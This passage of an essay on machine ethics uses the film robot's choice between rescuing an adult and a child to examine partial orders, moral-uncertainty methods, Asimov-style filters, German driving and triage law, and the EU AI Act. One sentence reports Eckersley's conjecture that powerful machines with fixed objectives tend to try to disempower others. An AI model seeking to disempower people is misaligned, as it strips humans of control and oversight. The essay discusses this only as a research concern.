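With weights from 1 to 6, the robot behaves like the hesitant rescuer. It ranks the adult first if the girl's chance is below 7.5%, and the girl first if her chance is above 45%. Between those figures it has no ranking of the two rescues, and raising the girl's chance from 11% to 12% does not give it one. It still ranks a 12% chance of saving the girl above an 11% chance, because 12% is better at every weight.

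The robot has to make these comparisons one weight at a time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention utility intervals as one way to represent gaps. The girl's rescue would have an interval of 0.11 to 0.66 at an 11% chance of saving her, and 0.12 to 0.72 at a 12% chance. Because these intervals overlap, a robot that looked only for overlap would treat the two rescues as unranked, even though the second is better.

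A partial order can often pick a best action, despite Hibbard's worry. In one of his examples, a robot police officer sees a hitman aim at a victim and must decide whether to shoot. Hibbard assigns 0.8 to an outcome in which only the victim survives unhurt and 0.2 to one in which only the hitman does, so the victim's life has four times the weight of the hitman's. With his probabilities, shooting scores 0.764 and holding fire scores 0.36. Shooting scores higher at any weight above about 1.13, so a designer who could say only that the victim's life counts between 1.5 and 10 times as much as the hitman's would get the same decision.

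In the river case, the ends of the range do matter. With a range of 1 to 4, the robot goes to Spooner, but with a range of 1 to 4.2, the rescues are unranked. The measures of the value of a life discussed earlier run from 1 to about 4.4, so a designer who included them all would get an unranked pair. Without the two measures that give the strongest priority to short lives, the range would end at about 2.3, and the robot would go to Spooner. A designer who uses a range does not have to choose one exact weight, but still has to decide which moral views are reasonable enough to include.

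### Eckersley's theorems

Eckersley's more ambitious argument for partial orders starts from results in population ethics, which compares populations that may differ in size and membership. Gustaf Arrhenius proved that any complete ranking of populations implies at least one of six unwelcome conclusions. One is the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better.

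A simpler theorem of Arrhenius's uses four conditions, each of which seems reasonable:

- Quality: at least one equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population whose members all have very low positive welfare.
- Dominance addition: raising everyone's welfare and adding people with positive welfare doesn't make a population worse.
- Inequality aversion: if a few people are very well off and enough others are badly off, it is at least as good for everyone to have the same welfare, slightly above that of the badly off.
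- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is better.

Suppose the population in the quality condition is 1,000 people with a welfare of 100 each. Raising them to 101 and adding an enormous number of people at 1 is no worse, by dominance addition. Giving everyone a welfare of 2 is then at least as good, by inequality aversion, if the added group is large enough. Raising everyone to 3 is better still, by egalitarian dominance, so the last population must be better than the first. But its members all have very low welfare, so by the quality condition the first is at least as good as the last. No complete ranking can satisfy all four conditions.

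A partial order avoids the contradiction by leaving some of these comparisons open. Eckersley proves that at least two of the conditions must become uncertain. If a designer leaves only the comparison between the first and last populations unranked, the other three conditions still imply that the last is better than the first. The pair is then ranked in the order that the quality condition forbids.

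He also proves a version for machines that assign probabilities to rankings. Whichever complete ranking is correct violates at least one of the four conditions. The probabilities of violating each condition therefore add up to at least 100%, so at least one must be 25% or more. For a circle of n conditions, at least one must be 1/n or more.

Eckersley considers other responses to the theorem. A machine could learn its objective from people instead of being given a formula, but if it ends up with a complete ranking, the theorem applies to that ranking too. A designer could accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, as some philosophers do, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build one into a machine while people disagree so widely. He also conjectures that powerful machines with certain objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while machines with uncertain objectives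 will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of goals.

None of this shows that the two rescues in the river are unrankable. The four conditions conflict only because they allow comparisons between populations of different sizes. Spooner and the girl, however, both already exist, and the robot can save at most one of them. There is also no circle of preferences, since both rescues beat saving nobody and only one comparison remains. Eckersley has other machines in mind, such as systems that help allocate doctors' time or medical budgets, whose decisions can affect how many people are born. He thinks dilemmas about crashing cars have had too much attention.

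Eckersley's proof applies to any set of principles that produces a circular ranking, including some about existing people. For example, the earlier rule treated chances within five percentage points as tied and then favoured the younger person, so it could rank a child, a teenager and an adult in a circle. By his theorem, a partial order that contradicts none of that rule's rankings must leave at least two of the three pairs unranked. This problem does not arise for the film's robot, which chooses between two people whose chances differ by 34 points.

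### What an undecided robot can do in seconds

Eckersley lists several responses for a machine that has no ranking between its choices. It could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, search for a clearly better action, treat the unranked choices as equally good, or do research that might settle the question. He says that none of these responses is ideal and that the right one depends on the application.

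At the river, the robot can rule out doing nothing, because that ranks below both rescues. Moral research is too slow, although the manufacturer could do some before selling the robot. Gathering better information could help if it took only a moment. With weights from 1 to 6, a quick scan showing that the girl's chance was 2% would settle the choice in Spooner's favour, but a reading of 20% would leave the two rescues unranked.

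Treating the rescues as equally good works for a single choice but not as a general rule. If rescuing Spooner were exactly as good as rescuing the girl when her chance of survival is 11%, and also when it is 12%, then a 12% chance would be no better for her than an 11% chance, which is false. The robot can pick either rescue without treating them as equally good.

The machine could also pick at random, but only when the acceptable weights favoured different rescues. Eckersley sees some merit in this, because a machine that samples from the reasonable options won't systematically favour one objective over another. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues exclude random choices from their system in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions.

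A robot usually has no time to ask a human, but Spooner told it what he wanted without being asked. A robot that uses a partial order can let his instruction decide between unranked rescues without affecting ranked ones. With weights from 1 to 6, it would obey him and go to the girl. It would still ignore a shout to let a lone swimmer drown, because saving the swimmer is better than saving nobody at every weight. A robot that adds points for obedience to a single total can't always do both.

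### Putting probabilities on moral theories

A range treats all its weights alike, even if the designer finds some much more plausible than others. Another approach is to assign each moral theory a credence, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is right, rather than about facts such as the girl's chance of survival.

The best-known rule for acting under moral uncertainty is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Each theory gives every action a number for how choiceworthy it is, and the machine multiplies these numbers by its credences and adds them up:

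EC(a) = Σ C(t) × CW(a, t)

Here a is an action, C(t) is the credence in theory t, and CW(a, t) is the choiceworthiness of a according to t. The rule treats moral theories the way expected utility theory treats possible outcomes.

Suppose one theory counts the two lives equally and another counts the child's life ten times as much as the adult's. Let q be the credence in the tenfold theory. If the adult's survival is worth 1 on both theories, the child's is worth 1 on the first and 10 on the second:

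Go to the adult: 0.45

Go to the child: 0.11 × (1 − q) + 1.10 × q = 0.11 + 0.99q

The robot goes to the child if q is above about 34%. But the theories could instead agree on the child. If her survival is worth 1 on both, the adult's is worth 1 on the first and 0.1 on the second:

Go to the adult: 0.45 × (1 − q) + 0.045 × q = 0.45 − 0.405q

Go to the child: 0.11

Now the robot goes to the child only if q is above about 84%. At a credence of 50%, it would save the child on the first scale and the adult on the second. Each theory on its own ranks the rescues the same way on both scales, and nothing in either theory shows which scale is right. The tenfold theory could mean that children's lives are worth more than the equal theory implies or that adults' lives are worth less, and the difference matters only when a machine combines the two theories.

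The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000 that every theory should have the same gap in value between its best and worst options in each choice. If the options are the two rescues and saving nobody, the robot then goes to the child when q is above about 56%. Without the option of saving nobody, the threshold is 50%. Oddly, an option that both theories reject can change which person the robot saves.

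### Fanaticism

Large numbers cause a related problem. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time to deal with only one of two rooms. It can see a collapsed person in the room on the right who will die without its help. Four people live in the room on the left, and there is a 50% chance that they are at home. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory and 1% in a theory on which it has an absolute duty to save anyone in immediate danger.

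| | Utilitarian theory (99%) | Duty theory (1%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, although it is almost certain of a theory that favours going left. With these figures, a credence of about 1 in 9,000 in the duty theory would be enough for it to go right. The same could happen in the river rescue. If the adult's survival is worth 1 on every theory, and the child's life is worth a million times the adult's on one of them, a credence of about three in a million in that theory would be enough for the robot to go to the child.

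Szabo and colleagues prove that under expected choiceworthiness, any theory can determine the choice, however small the credence in it, if the values it assigns are large enough. They propose two alternatives. The first discards the most extreme evaluations of each action, up to a set share of the total credence, before taking the average. If it discards up to 10% at each end, the firefighting robot ignores the duty theory and goes left. The second compares the median evaluation of each action, weighted by credence, so a theory with a credence below 50% can never determine the choice just by assigning extreme values.

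With two theories, the median follows the one with more than half the credence. In the river case, the robot would go to the child if its credence in the tenfold theory was above 50%, whichever scale the designer used. With three or more theories, the scale can matter again. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that the median also has a serious drawback, because a theory with 51% of the credence always wins, even if two actions differ little under that theory and one of them is catastrophic under the others. They suspect that the best solution is a compromise that uses moderate trimming.

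Their example also depends on the scale. Dividing all the duty theory's numbers by 10,000 wouldn't change its ranking of the rooms, but the robot would then go left, because that would score −1.00 and the alternative about −1.98. Szabo and colleagues assume that the theories already share a scale, and argue that large differences in magnitude can reflect how strong an obligation is. If so, the robot's designers need to explain why a duty to one person is worth thousands of times as much as a life on the utilitarian theory.

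### Voting and hypothetical retrospection

Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman proposed that machines settle such conflicts by voting. As Kolker and colleagues describe the system, each theory has a limited budget of votes to spend as the machine acts, and its credence determines its influence. In a single choice between two rescues, with every theory voting for its favourite in proportion to its credence, the robot would go to the child if the tenfold theory had more than 50% of the credence. An earlier paper, *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023), points out that it is hard to convert both utilitarian and duty-based theories into votes, because utilitarian theories score actions while duty-based theories tend only to classify them as permissible or not.

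That paper's alternative is hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A decision-maker imagines looking back from each possible outcome and asks whether the decision was defensible given what was known at the time. Suppose someone can have an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. The procedure favours the coin, because someone who tosses it and loses can still defend the choice as a good bet, while someone who takes the apple has missed a good chance of something far better.

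To automate this, Kolker and colleagues look for objections to each outcome. On a given theory, an outcome faces an objection if the other action could have led to a better outcome and had better prospects when the machine chose. The machine then picks the action least likely to end in an outcome with an objection. In one test, a university library system could use other students' borrowing records to recommend a book to a student who had left revision too late. The system recommended the book when only the student's chance of passing mattered, but not when its designers added a rule against misusing personal data.

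Applied to the river with the equal and tenfold theories, the procedure sends the robot to the girl:

- If the robot goes to Spooner, the tenfold theory supports an objection whether he lives or dies, because going to the girl had the higher expected value and could have ended better.
- If the robot goes to the girl and she dies, the equal theory supports an objection, because Spooner had better odds.
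- If the robot goes to the girl and she lives, neither theory supports an objection, since the equal theory ranks her survival level with his.

Going to Spooner therefore always leads to an objection, while going to the girl does so 89% of the time. The calculation compares outcomes only within each theory, so it needs no common scale. But it also ignores credences, so a theory that 1% of people accept counts as much as one that 99% accept, unless the designer gives one theory strict priority over the other. Any weight above 4.09 has the same effect as a weight of ten, so a designer could send the robot to the girl just by adding one theory to the list.

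The 2025 version applies the procedure to plans with many steps. Kolker and colleagues tested it on Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and can either wait 200 minutes for a delivery or steal some from his neighbour Carla. In every ten minutes without insulin, Hal has a 60% chance of dying and Carla a 10% chance. The planner selected theft when the two people's welfare had equal priority, but had Hal stay at home when Carla's came first, because theft would put her at some risk. Adding a rule against theft with equal priority didn't change the decision, but it more than doubled the plan's score for objections.

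These runs took between 52 and 77 milliseconds on a laptop, so a robot could apply the method to two rescues in time. Larger problems are harder because the number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the length of a plan. Kolker and colleagues recommend the planner only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

The planner's scoring formula also has a flaw that could change who is rescued from the river. It multiplies each outcome's probability by the number of objections to it, and each better outcome of the rival plan counts as a separate objection. Suppose the designers split Spooner's survival into surviving unhurt and surviving with a bruise, and value the second very slightly less. The outcome in which the robot tries to save the girl and she dies then faces two objections instead of one. The score for going to her rises from 0.89 to 1.78, while the score for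 going to Spooner stays at 1, so the robot goes to Spooner. The 2023 version checks only whether an outcome faces any objection, so it would still send the robot to the girl.

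## Rules that bar age and other traits from the calculation

Some people think a robot should ignore age, whatever weight a moral theory would give it. A designer can build this in with a constraint that applies before the robot maximises anything. Some constraints remove options, so the robot discards every act that breaks a rule and picks the best of the rest. Others remove inputs, so the robot scores every act without using certain facts.

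Once an act is discarded, the robot can't choose it, however well it would have scored. A barred fact, such as age, can't affect the choice directly. Engineers can test this by swapping the two people's ages in the robot's data, leaving the chances of survival at 45% and 11%, and checking that the robot makes the same choice.

### Asimov's First Law as a filter

The First Law forbids a robot from injuring a human being or letting one come to harm through inaction. The robot at the river breaks this law whether it goes to the adult, goes to the child or stands still, so a strict filter rules out all three acts.

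A designer could weaken the filter so that it removes an act only if another act is better for somebody and worse for nobody. The filter then removes standing still, because either rescue is better for the person saved and worse for nobody. Both rescues remain, and the law still doesn't determine which one to carry out.

Another way to repair the law is to have the robot minimise the expected number of breaches. Here that means the expected number of deaths, so the robot goes to the adult. But this turns the law into an ordinary objective, which would let a robot surgeon kill one patient for organs that save five, since one breach is fewer than five.

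The designer can avoid this by splitting the law in two. The ban on injuring people still rules out acts first, and the robot then chooses whichever remaining act allows the least harm. This stops the surgeon, but the river robot still rescues Spooner, because doing so injures nobody.

### Barring age, survival chance or both

The result in the river depends on which facts the filter removes.

| Facts the robot may use | What it compares | Robot goes to |
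|---|---|---|
| Age and survival chance | 0.45 against 0.11 × w | Adult if w is below 4.09, child if it is above |
| Survival chance only | 0.45 against 0.11 | Adult |
| Age only | 35 against 12 | Child, if the rule favours the young |
| Neither | Nothing | No choice without a tie-breaker |

With age barred, the robot can't use any of the arguments for giving the girl's life extra weight, such as that she has lived only 12 years. The filter protects old people from a rule that favours the young, but it also prevents the priority for children that Spooner seems to want.

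If the rules bar both age and chance of survival, the calculation treats the child and the adult only as two people who will drown without help. The robot could toss a coin, but that would save fewer people on average than always going to the adult. It could also go to the nearer car, but someone it reaches sooner is more likely to survive, so using distance would bring back some of the information that the rules removed.

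### Germany's rules for self-driving cars

The best-known rule of this kind comes from the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by Germany's transport minister and chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. For accidents that a car can't avoid, the commission's ninth rule strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features, including age, gender and physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, though the commission added that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

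Those last two parts look inconsistent, but the commission reconciles them by comparing the software to a vaccine. A vaccine harms a few people, but nobody knows in advance who they will be, so having it is in everyone's interest. Similarly, software that minimises casualties can be acceptable if it lowers every road user's risk equally before anyone knows who will be in the accident. This resembles Harsanyi's argument about choosing without knowing which victim you are.

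The argument supports a ban on using age less well than it supports saving more people. A car that spared children would lower a child's risk more than an adult's on any given day, so it fails the commission's test. But the rule might treat people equally over a whole life, since every adult was once a child. The ban therefore needs a further reason. The commission appealed to the dignity of the individual, which it considered incompatible with trading one life against another.

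Von Ungern-Sternberg (2019), in *Tod durch Algorithmus?*, raises the related concern that if algorithms are allowed to decide on life and death, people could take this as approval of the idea that lives have unequal value. This is a stronger objection to giving a child's life a weight of 5 than to comparing survival chances. A robot that goes to Spooner because he is more likely to live hasn't ranked his life above the girl's, though her parents might not easily accept this distinction.

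The commission was mainly concerned with cars that would themselves kill someone. In the river case, the robot endangers nobody, and both people will die unless it acts. The commission also discussed cases in which several lives are already under immediate threat. It thought it would seem reasonable to demand the action that leads to the fewest deaths, which in the river case means going to the adult. But its members couldn't agree on every point and recommended further study.

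They were also wary of programming such choices at all. Under their eighth rule, a genuine decision between one human life and another can't be programmed so that it is "ethically unquestionable". The Technical University of Munich asked one member, the business ethicist Christoph Lütge, whether a car that must hit someone should hit a child or an older person. The interview, *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, carries the headline "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". But the car must still hit one of them, and a programmer who leaves age out has decided that the child gets no preference.

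In 2021 Germany wrote part of the ninth rule into law. Its road traffic act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), requires autonomous vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that aims to avoid and reduce harm. If the system can't avoid harm altogether, it must give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weight those lives by personal characteristics. The clause was still in force, with the same wording, after an amendment in May 2026.

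The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) includes the government's explanation of the clause, which gives age, sex and physical or mental constitution as examples of such characteristics. The explanation bases the rule on the constitutional guarantees of human dignity and of life and physical integrity. The law sets only a general framework because, according to the explanation, regulating dilemmas one by one would leave gaps. The clause doesn't repeat the commission's ban on offsetting victims.

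It is less clear whether a car may use people's chances of survival. How likely someone is to survive a collision depends partly on their size and frailty, which are part of their physical constitution. On a strict reading, a German car could consider how fast it would hit each person but not how well each person's body would withstand the impact. Leben's algorithm, which compares each person's chance of surviving a crash, might then be illegal if its estimates used facts about people's bodies. On a looser reading, the clause bars only differences in how much a life counts, and a survival chance is a prediction about what will happen. The film's robot complies on the looser reading. On the strict reading, whether it complies depends on why the girl's chance was only 11%. It would comply if the reason was that her car had sunk deeper, but not if it was that she was too small to last in the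 water.

### The German triage statute

Germany's rule for hospitals came from a constitutional complaint. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people with severe disabilities complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that nothing protected them if intensive care ran short. In December 2021, the court agreed and ruled that the legislature had violated the constitution by failing to ensure that nobody would be disadvantaged because of a disability when scarce treatment was allocated (Bundesverfassungsgericht, press release, *Der Gesetzgeber muss Vorkehrungen zum Schutz behinderter Menschen*, 2021).

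Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) describes how it worked. Doctors could allocate scarce intensive care only by a patient's current and short-term probability of survival. The section expressly barred them from considering disability, age or frailty. Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care generally had to examine the patients independently and agree. The rule applied only if an infectious disease had at least partly caused the shortage, so it would not have covered a car crash.

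The film's robot applied much the same criterion. It compared the two people's chances of surviving the accident and, as far as the film shows, gave no weight to age. Two doctors applying section 5c would have had to treat Spooner, who had a 45% chance, rather than the girl, who had an 11% chance. The girl might have lived another 68 years and Spooner another 45, but this could not have helped her because the section counted only "short-term" survival.

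Another part of the section prohibited doctors from taking treatment away from one patient to give it to another with better prospects. Under the same rule, a robot that had already started to rescue the girl from the river would have to continue, even if it then noticed Spooner and his 45% chance of survival. The robot would apply the survival criterion only if it found both people before starting to rescue either.

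Doctors challenged section 5c, and the Federal Constitutional Court declared it void on 23 September 2025. The official notice of the ruling, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), records that the section was incompatible with the freedom to practise an occupation. According to the Library of Congress, a law may restrict doctors' choice of treatment only if the body that passes it has the power to do so, and the court held that the power to regulate triage belongs to the federal states. Because it decided the case on this ground, the court did not rule on whether survival probability was an acceptable criterion or whether the law could bar age. Two of the eight judges dissented from the ruling.

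A 2025 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a site for constitutional law, complained that the court had faulted "the legislature" for inaction in 2021 and then ruled four years later that the federal parliament wasn't the legislature in question. A January 2024 post on the site had criticized the section from the doctors' side, arguing that the ban on withdrawing treatment made the other triage rules practically irrelevant. Patients rarely arrive at the same moment, so under such a ban the first to arrive would usually keep the bed, regardless of the survival estimates.

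The federal and state disability commissioners, in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), called on the states to agree on uniform rules at once. The duty to protect disabled patients under the 2021 ruling still stands, and each state may pass a law like section 5c. Meanwhile, the federal rule no longer binds doctors, as the law firm Heuking notes in *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025). Germany therefore entered 2026 with a national ban on weighting lives by age in autonomous cars but not in intensive care.

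### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) regulates triage software but doesn't set a criterion for triage. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes systems that evaluate or prioritize emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or ambulances, or triage patients in emergency care. A household robot that happened to pass a river might fall outside the list, because its maker didn't intend it for any of these uses. A robot sold for rescue work that ranked casualties would be much more likely to fall within it.

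The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, document how it works, and make it keep logs. The provider must also examine the training data for biases that could endanger people or lead to discrimination, and design the system so a human can oversee and override it. A public hospital or ambulance service must assess such a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

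These duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

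These duties do not specify how much a child's life should count. A system that used only survival chances and one that also gave extra weight to youth could both meet the logging and oversight requirements, although the second would have to withstand a challenge under discrimination law.

### Survival chance as a proxy

Critics object that the survival criterion can bring age and disability back into the decision, because measurements of the body are often proxies, or stand-ins, for age.

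Suppose that 20% of children and 40% of adults survive a certain kind of accident, and that body weight makes no difference by itself. (The figures are an illustration.) Engineers remove age from the records but keep a note of whether each casualty weighed less than 50 kilograms. Of the lighter casualties, 90% are children, and of the heavier ones, 5% are. The model then gives:

Under 50 kg: 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 40% = 22%

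50 kg or more: 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 40% = 39%

The difference between children and adults was 20 percentage points, and 17 of those points now appear as a difference between light and heavy people. The filter also creates a new error, because a small adult with a true survival chance of 40% now gets an estimate of 22% and could lose a place to someone less likely to live.

For disabled patients, part of the problem is that estimates of their chances of survival may be wrong. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Benachteiligungsrisiken von Menschen mit Behinderung in der Triage* (2021) lists unconscious stereotyping and the assumption of other illnesses among the risks they face in triage. Suppose a doctor gives a wheelchair user a 30% chance when the true figure is 50%, and so treats another patient whose chance is 40%. In 100 such cases, about ten more people die than if the estimates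 had been right. Correcting the estimates would be fairer and would also save lives. The same applies to a robot whose training data contain too few children.

The case is harder when the estimate is accurate. If the girl really has an 11% chance because her body is small, the robot has made no mistake, but she still isn't rescued because of her age. Critics can say that this gives children lower priority for a trait they didn't choose, much as QALYs give lower priority to disabled patients.

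Defenders of the criterion reply that more people die if the robot ignores survival chances. If it tosses a coin instead, the expected loss is half the difference between the two chances. That is 170 lives per 1,000 accidents in the river case, but it would be only 25 if the chances were 45% and 40%. The reply is therefore strong in the river case but much weaker when two patients have similar chances, because a hospital could then ignore the difference and lose few additional lives.

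A compromise is to count only how the accident affects the chance of survival, for example through the depth of the water, and to leave out the effect of the person's body. Suppose an adult in the girl's position would have had a 50% chance. The robot would use that figure for her and go to her instead of Spooner, whose chance is 45%, even though her real chance is 11%. The adjustment has the same effect as a weight of about 4.5 on her life (0.50 divided by 0.11), so a designer who rejects that weight needs to explain why the adjustment is acceptable.

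Section 5c took a more modest approach by allowing doctors to consider only short-term survival. Many disabilities and much of ageing shorten a person's life without affecting whether they survive the next few weeks. A short horizon keeps those effects out of the calculation, but it doesn't protect a patient whose age or disability makes the present emergency more dangerous.

### Barring a trait or giving it a weight of zero

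Giving age a weight of zero produces the same final score as filtering it out. If age adds nothing to the value of a survivor, the child's life counts the same as the adult's (w = 1), and the robot goes to Spooner, as it would without data on their ages.

This holds only for facts, because for acts a weight of zero does the opposite of a filter. A robot that gives "kills a bystander" a weight of zero ignores the killing when it chooses an act, while a robot with a filter excludes every act that kills a bystander.

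Even when the barred trait is a fact such as age, giving it zero weight works only if the designer applies the zero to the right part of the calculation. If a robot counts life-years by subtracting each person's age from 80, setting a separate bonus for youth to zero would still leave the girl with 68 years and Spooner with 45. An input filter that withheld their ages would prevent the robot from doing the subtraction.

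In the survival model, setting the weight on age to zero can remove more of age's influence than a filter does. In the body-weight example, a model fitted with both age and body weight attributes the whole difference in survival to age. If engineers then set the weight on age to zero, light and heavy people get the same estimate. If they instead delete age before fitting the model, it uses body weight as a proxy for age, and most of the difference remains. So engineers who want to keep age out of the decision may first have to include it in the model. Setting its weight to zero then makes the model less accurate, because it overestimates children's chances and underestimates adults'.

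Auditors need the barred facts because they cannot check whether a model is unfair to disabled patients without knowing which patients are disabled. The AI Act lets providers process sensitive data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. A sensible filter therefore withholds age and disability from the part of the machine that chooses but keeps them available to auditors.

A weight of zero on age is also easier to change than a filter that bars age from the calculation. If the robot learns its weights from people's choices, a starting weight of zero won't last, because users of the Moral Machine clearly preferred to spare the young. A filter would stay in place whatever people chose. Whether that is an advantage depends on why the designer ignores age. A designer who thinks age has no bearing on the value of a rescue can set the weight to zero and revise it if a better argument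 appears. But a designer who thinks the girl should come first, and still doesn't want manufacturers or governments to rank citizens by age, has a reason to bar age from the calculation without any reason to believe its correct weight is zero.

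## Whether a machine should make this calculation at all

A robot that has no information about age would still compare Spooner's 45% chance of survival with the child's 11%. On the second reading of Spooner's complaint, the robot was wrong to make that comparison at all, because a decent rescuer would have seen a drowning child and gone to her.

### One thought too many

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument of this kind in his essay "Persons, Character, and Morality". A man can save either his wife or a stranger. A utilitarian can defend saving the wife, perhaps because people are happier when they can rely on their families. Williams thought a husband who needed this defence would have "one thought too many". His wife might hope he saved her because she was his wife, and not also because he thought morality permitted it.

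Grau discusses the integrity objection, which holds that people build their lives around commitments such as a marriage, and that a theory requiring them to justify every commitment impartially before acting on it cuts them off from their own motives. He connects this objection with similar worries from Michael Stocker and Susan Wolf. Stocker thought that such theories separate what moves a person to act from what justifies the act. Wolf thought that a person governed completely by morality would hardly have a life of their own.

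Utilitarians can reply that their theory is only a standard for judging acts, so the husband doesn't have to calculate. Grau doesn't think this answers the objection. The theory still justifies the rescue by its benefit to everyone, and Williams objected to that justification as well as to the husband's calculating.

The husband example fits the river rescue badly, because the robot has no tie to either victim. Spooner had no tie to Sarah either. When he calls her "somebody's baby", he is appealing to her parents' love, and her father would have been in the husband's position if he had been on the bank. The later scene in which Spooner orders Sonny to save Calvin fits a little better, since Spooner cares about her, but he is asking a robot to act on his attachment.

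The extra thought also has a different effect in the two cases. Williams's husband saves his wife whether or not he has it, while the robot's calculation at the river changes who lives. Mukerji suggests that the "one thought too many" leads the robot to choose the wrong act. But this assumes that saving Spooner was wrong, which is the point in dispute, whereas Williams could start from an act that almost everyone approves of.

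A defender of Spooner could drop the personal tie and say that a good rescuer needs only the thought "that's a child". This reason is much more impartial than the husband's, since it applies to every child and every rescuer. But the rescuer then has to weigh it against other impartial reasons, including the man's better odds of survival. Considering those odds is not callous. A lifeguard who swam past a conscious man to reach a child who was plainly dead would be wrong to ignore them.

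Spooner's other claim is that a human would have known what to do. There is some evidence that people favour the young. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), people drove a virtual car that had to hit one of two figures, and they tended to spare children over adults and adults over the elderly. They also hit standing adults more often than kneeling ones, so a figure's height seems to have influenced them too. *Who would you save?*, a study of children and mothers, found that mothers put younger lives first, but how strongly they did so depended on whether they were asked whom to save or whom to leave behind.

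Because these findings concern the victims' age and not their chances, they suggest that many people would lean towards saving Sarah if both rescues were equally likely to work, but they can't show that people would still choose her if her odds were a quarter of Spooner's. A preference that changes with the wording of the question is also weak support for the claim that humans simply know the answer.

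### Grau on robots without projects of their own

Grau finds the integrity objection powerful against human utilitarians but doubts that it has much force against machines. A robot's designers largely decide whether it has commitments that could conflict with impartial morality, and they can leave them out. A robot with no marriage, career or friends gives up nothing by treating everyone alike.

He takes this as a reason to keep robots simple. He thinks it might be wrong to build a machine that could ask whether its life had meaning, and then make it set aside its own projects whenever that would maximize total utility. He adds the qualification that some robots may develop in ways their makers didn't foresee.

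One could object that Grau looks only at the rescuer's side. In Williams's example, the wife hopes her rescuer has a certain motive, and Sarah too might have wanted a rescuer who cared about her. But a robot without feelings wouldn't care about her, whether it was programmed to put children first or to compare survival chances. This lack of care counts against every kind of robot rescuer, but without a robot Spooner would presumably have drowned as well.

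Grau still rejects robots that treat humans as a utilitarian would because of the separateness of persons, which concerns the people an act affects rather than the one who acts. Designers can change a robot's motives, but this does nothing for a person the robot harms to benefit others. If the act violates someone's rights, it makes no difference whether a human or a machine does it. Grau concludes that Spooner may have had bad reasons for rejecting utilitarian robots, but that good reasons exist.

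Grau would still let robots that can feel but have no individual identity treat one another by utilitarian principles. He compares these robots to animals, for which the philosopher Robert Nozick had considered a similar view without fully accepting it. But Grau wouldn't want a utilitarian machine to advise humans on acts that affect other humans.

Grau's main example is a doctor who kills one patient for organs, which Grau describes as a violation of that patient's right to non-interference. The robot in the river case doesn't interfere with Sarah, so his argument supports only a ban on harming some people to help others. Under that ban, the robot could still compare survival chances when choosing whom to rescue.

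### The choice a designer makes in advance

The case for calculating starts from the fact that a robot already has a policy when it reaches the river. Mukerji points out that designers must choose the rules for an inflexible robot and the initial setup for one that makes its own moral choices. "Go to the nearest person" and "obey the first order you hear" are both policies, and each determines who lives in some accidents, even if the designer never thought about those accidents.

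In their textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents*, David Poole and Alan Mackworth discuss how much to spend on making schools safe in earthquakes. Officials can estimate the chance of an earthquake and the chance that a building will collapse with pupils inside, but many are reluctant to openly trade money against children's lives. Poole and Mackworth say that officials who avoid making this trade-off explicit tend to undervalue the children.

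Suppose that strengthening a school would cost $3 million and lower the chance of a collapse that kills 100 pupils by one percentage point. The work would save one life on average. An official who refuses to pay for it has acted as though a pupil's life were worth less than $3 million, and may still insist that nobody can put a price on a child. Parents can't challenge the figure because the official never wrote it down.

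Poole and Mackworth therefore want designers to state their utilities and test whether changing them changes the decision. In the river case, the robot goes to Spooner at any weight on the child's life below 4.09, so two people who favour weights of 1 and 3 don't have to settle their disagreement before the robot can act, but two who favour 3 and 6 do. Poole and Mackworth warn that if society avoids these uncomfortable conversations, AI tools will contain someone else's utilities.

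Their example weighs money against pupils, so it doesn't show that leaving the weight of a child's life unstated also harms the child when the choice is between a child and an adult. An unstated habit of saving children first would give Sarah far more weight than an explicit count of life-years does. The argument supports stating the weight openly, whether it is high or low.

Someone who objects to a robot calculating at the riverside could ask the designer to do the thinking beforehand. The designer might compare many possible accidents and then give the robot a simple rule, such as going to a child whenever the child's chance of survival is at least 10%. The robot would still have to estimate that chance, but it wouldn't weigh one person against the other. This also avoids most of Williams's objection. Impartial reasoning seems cold in a husband whose wife is drowning, but most people would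 want it from an engineer who doesn't know who will fall in.

### Whether people would trust the robot

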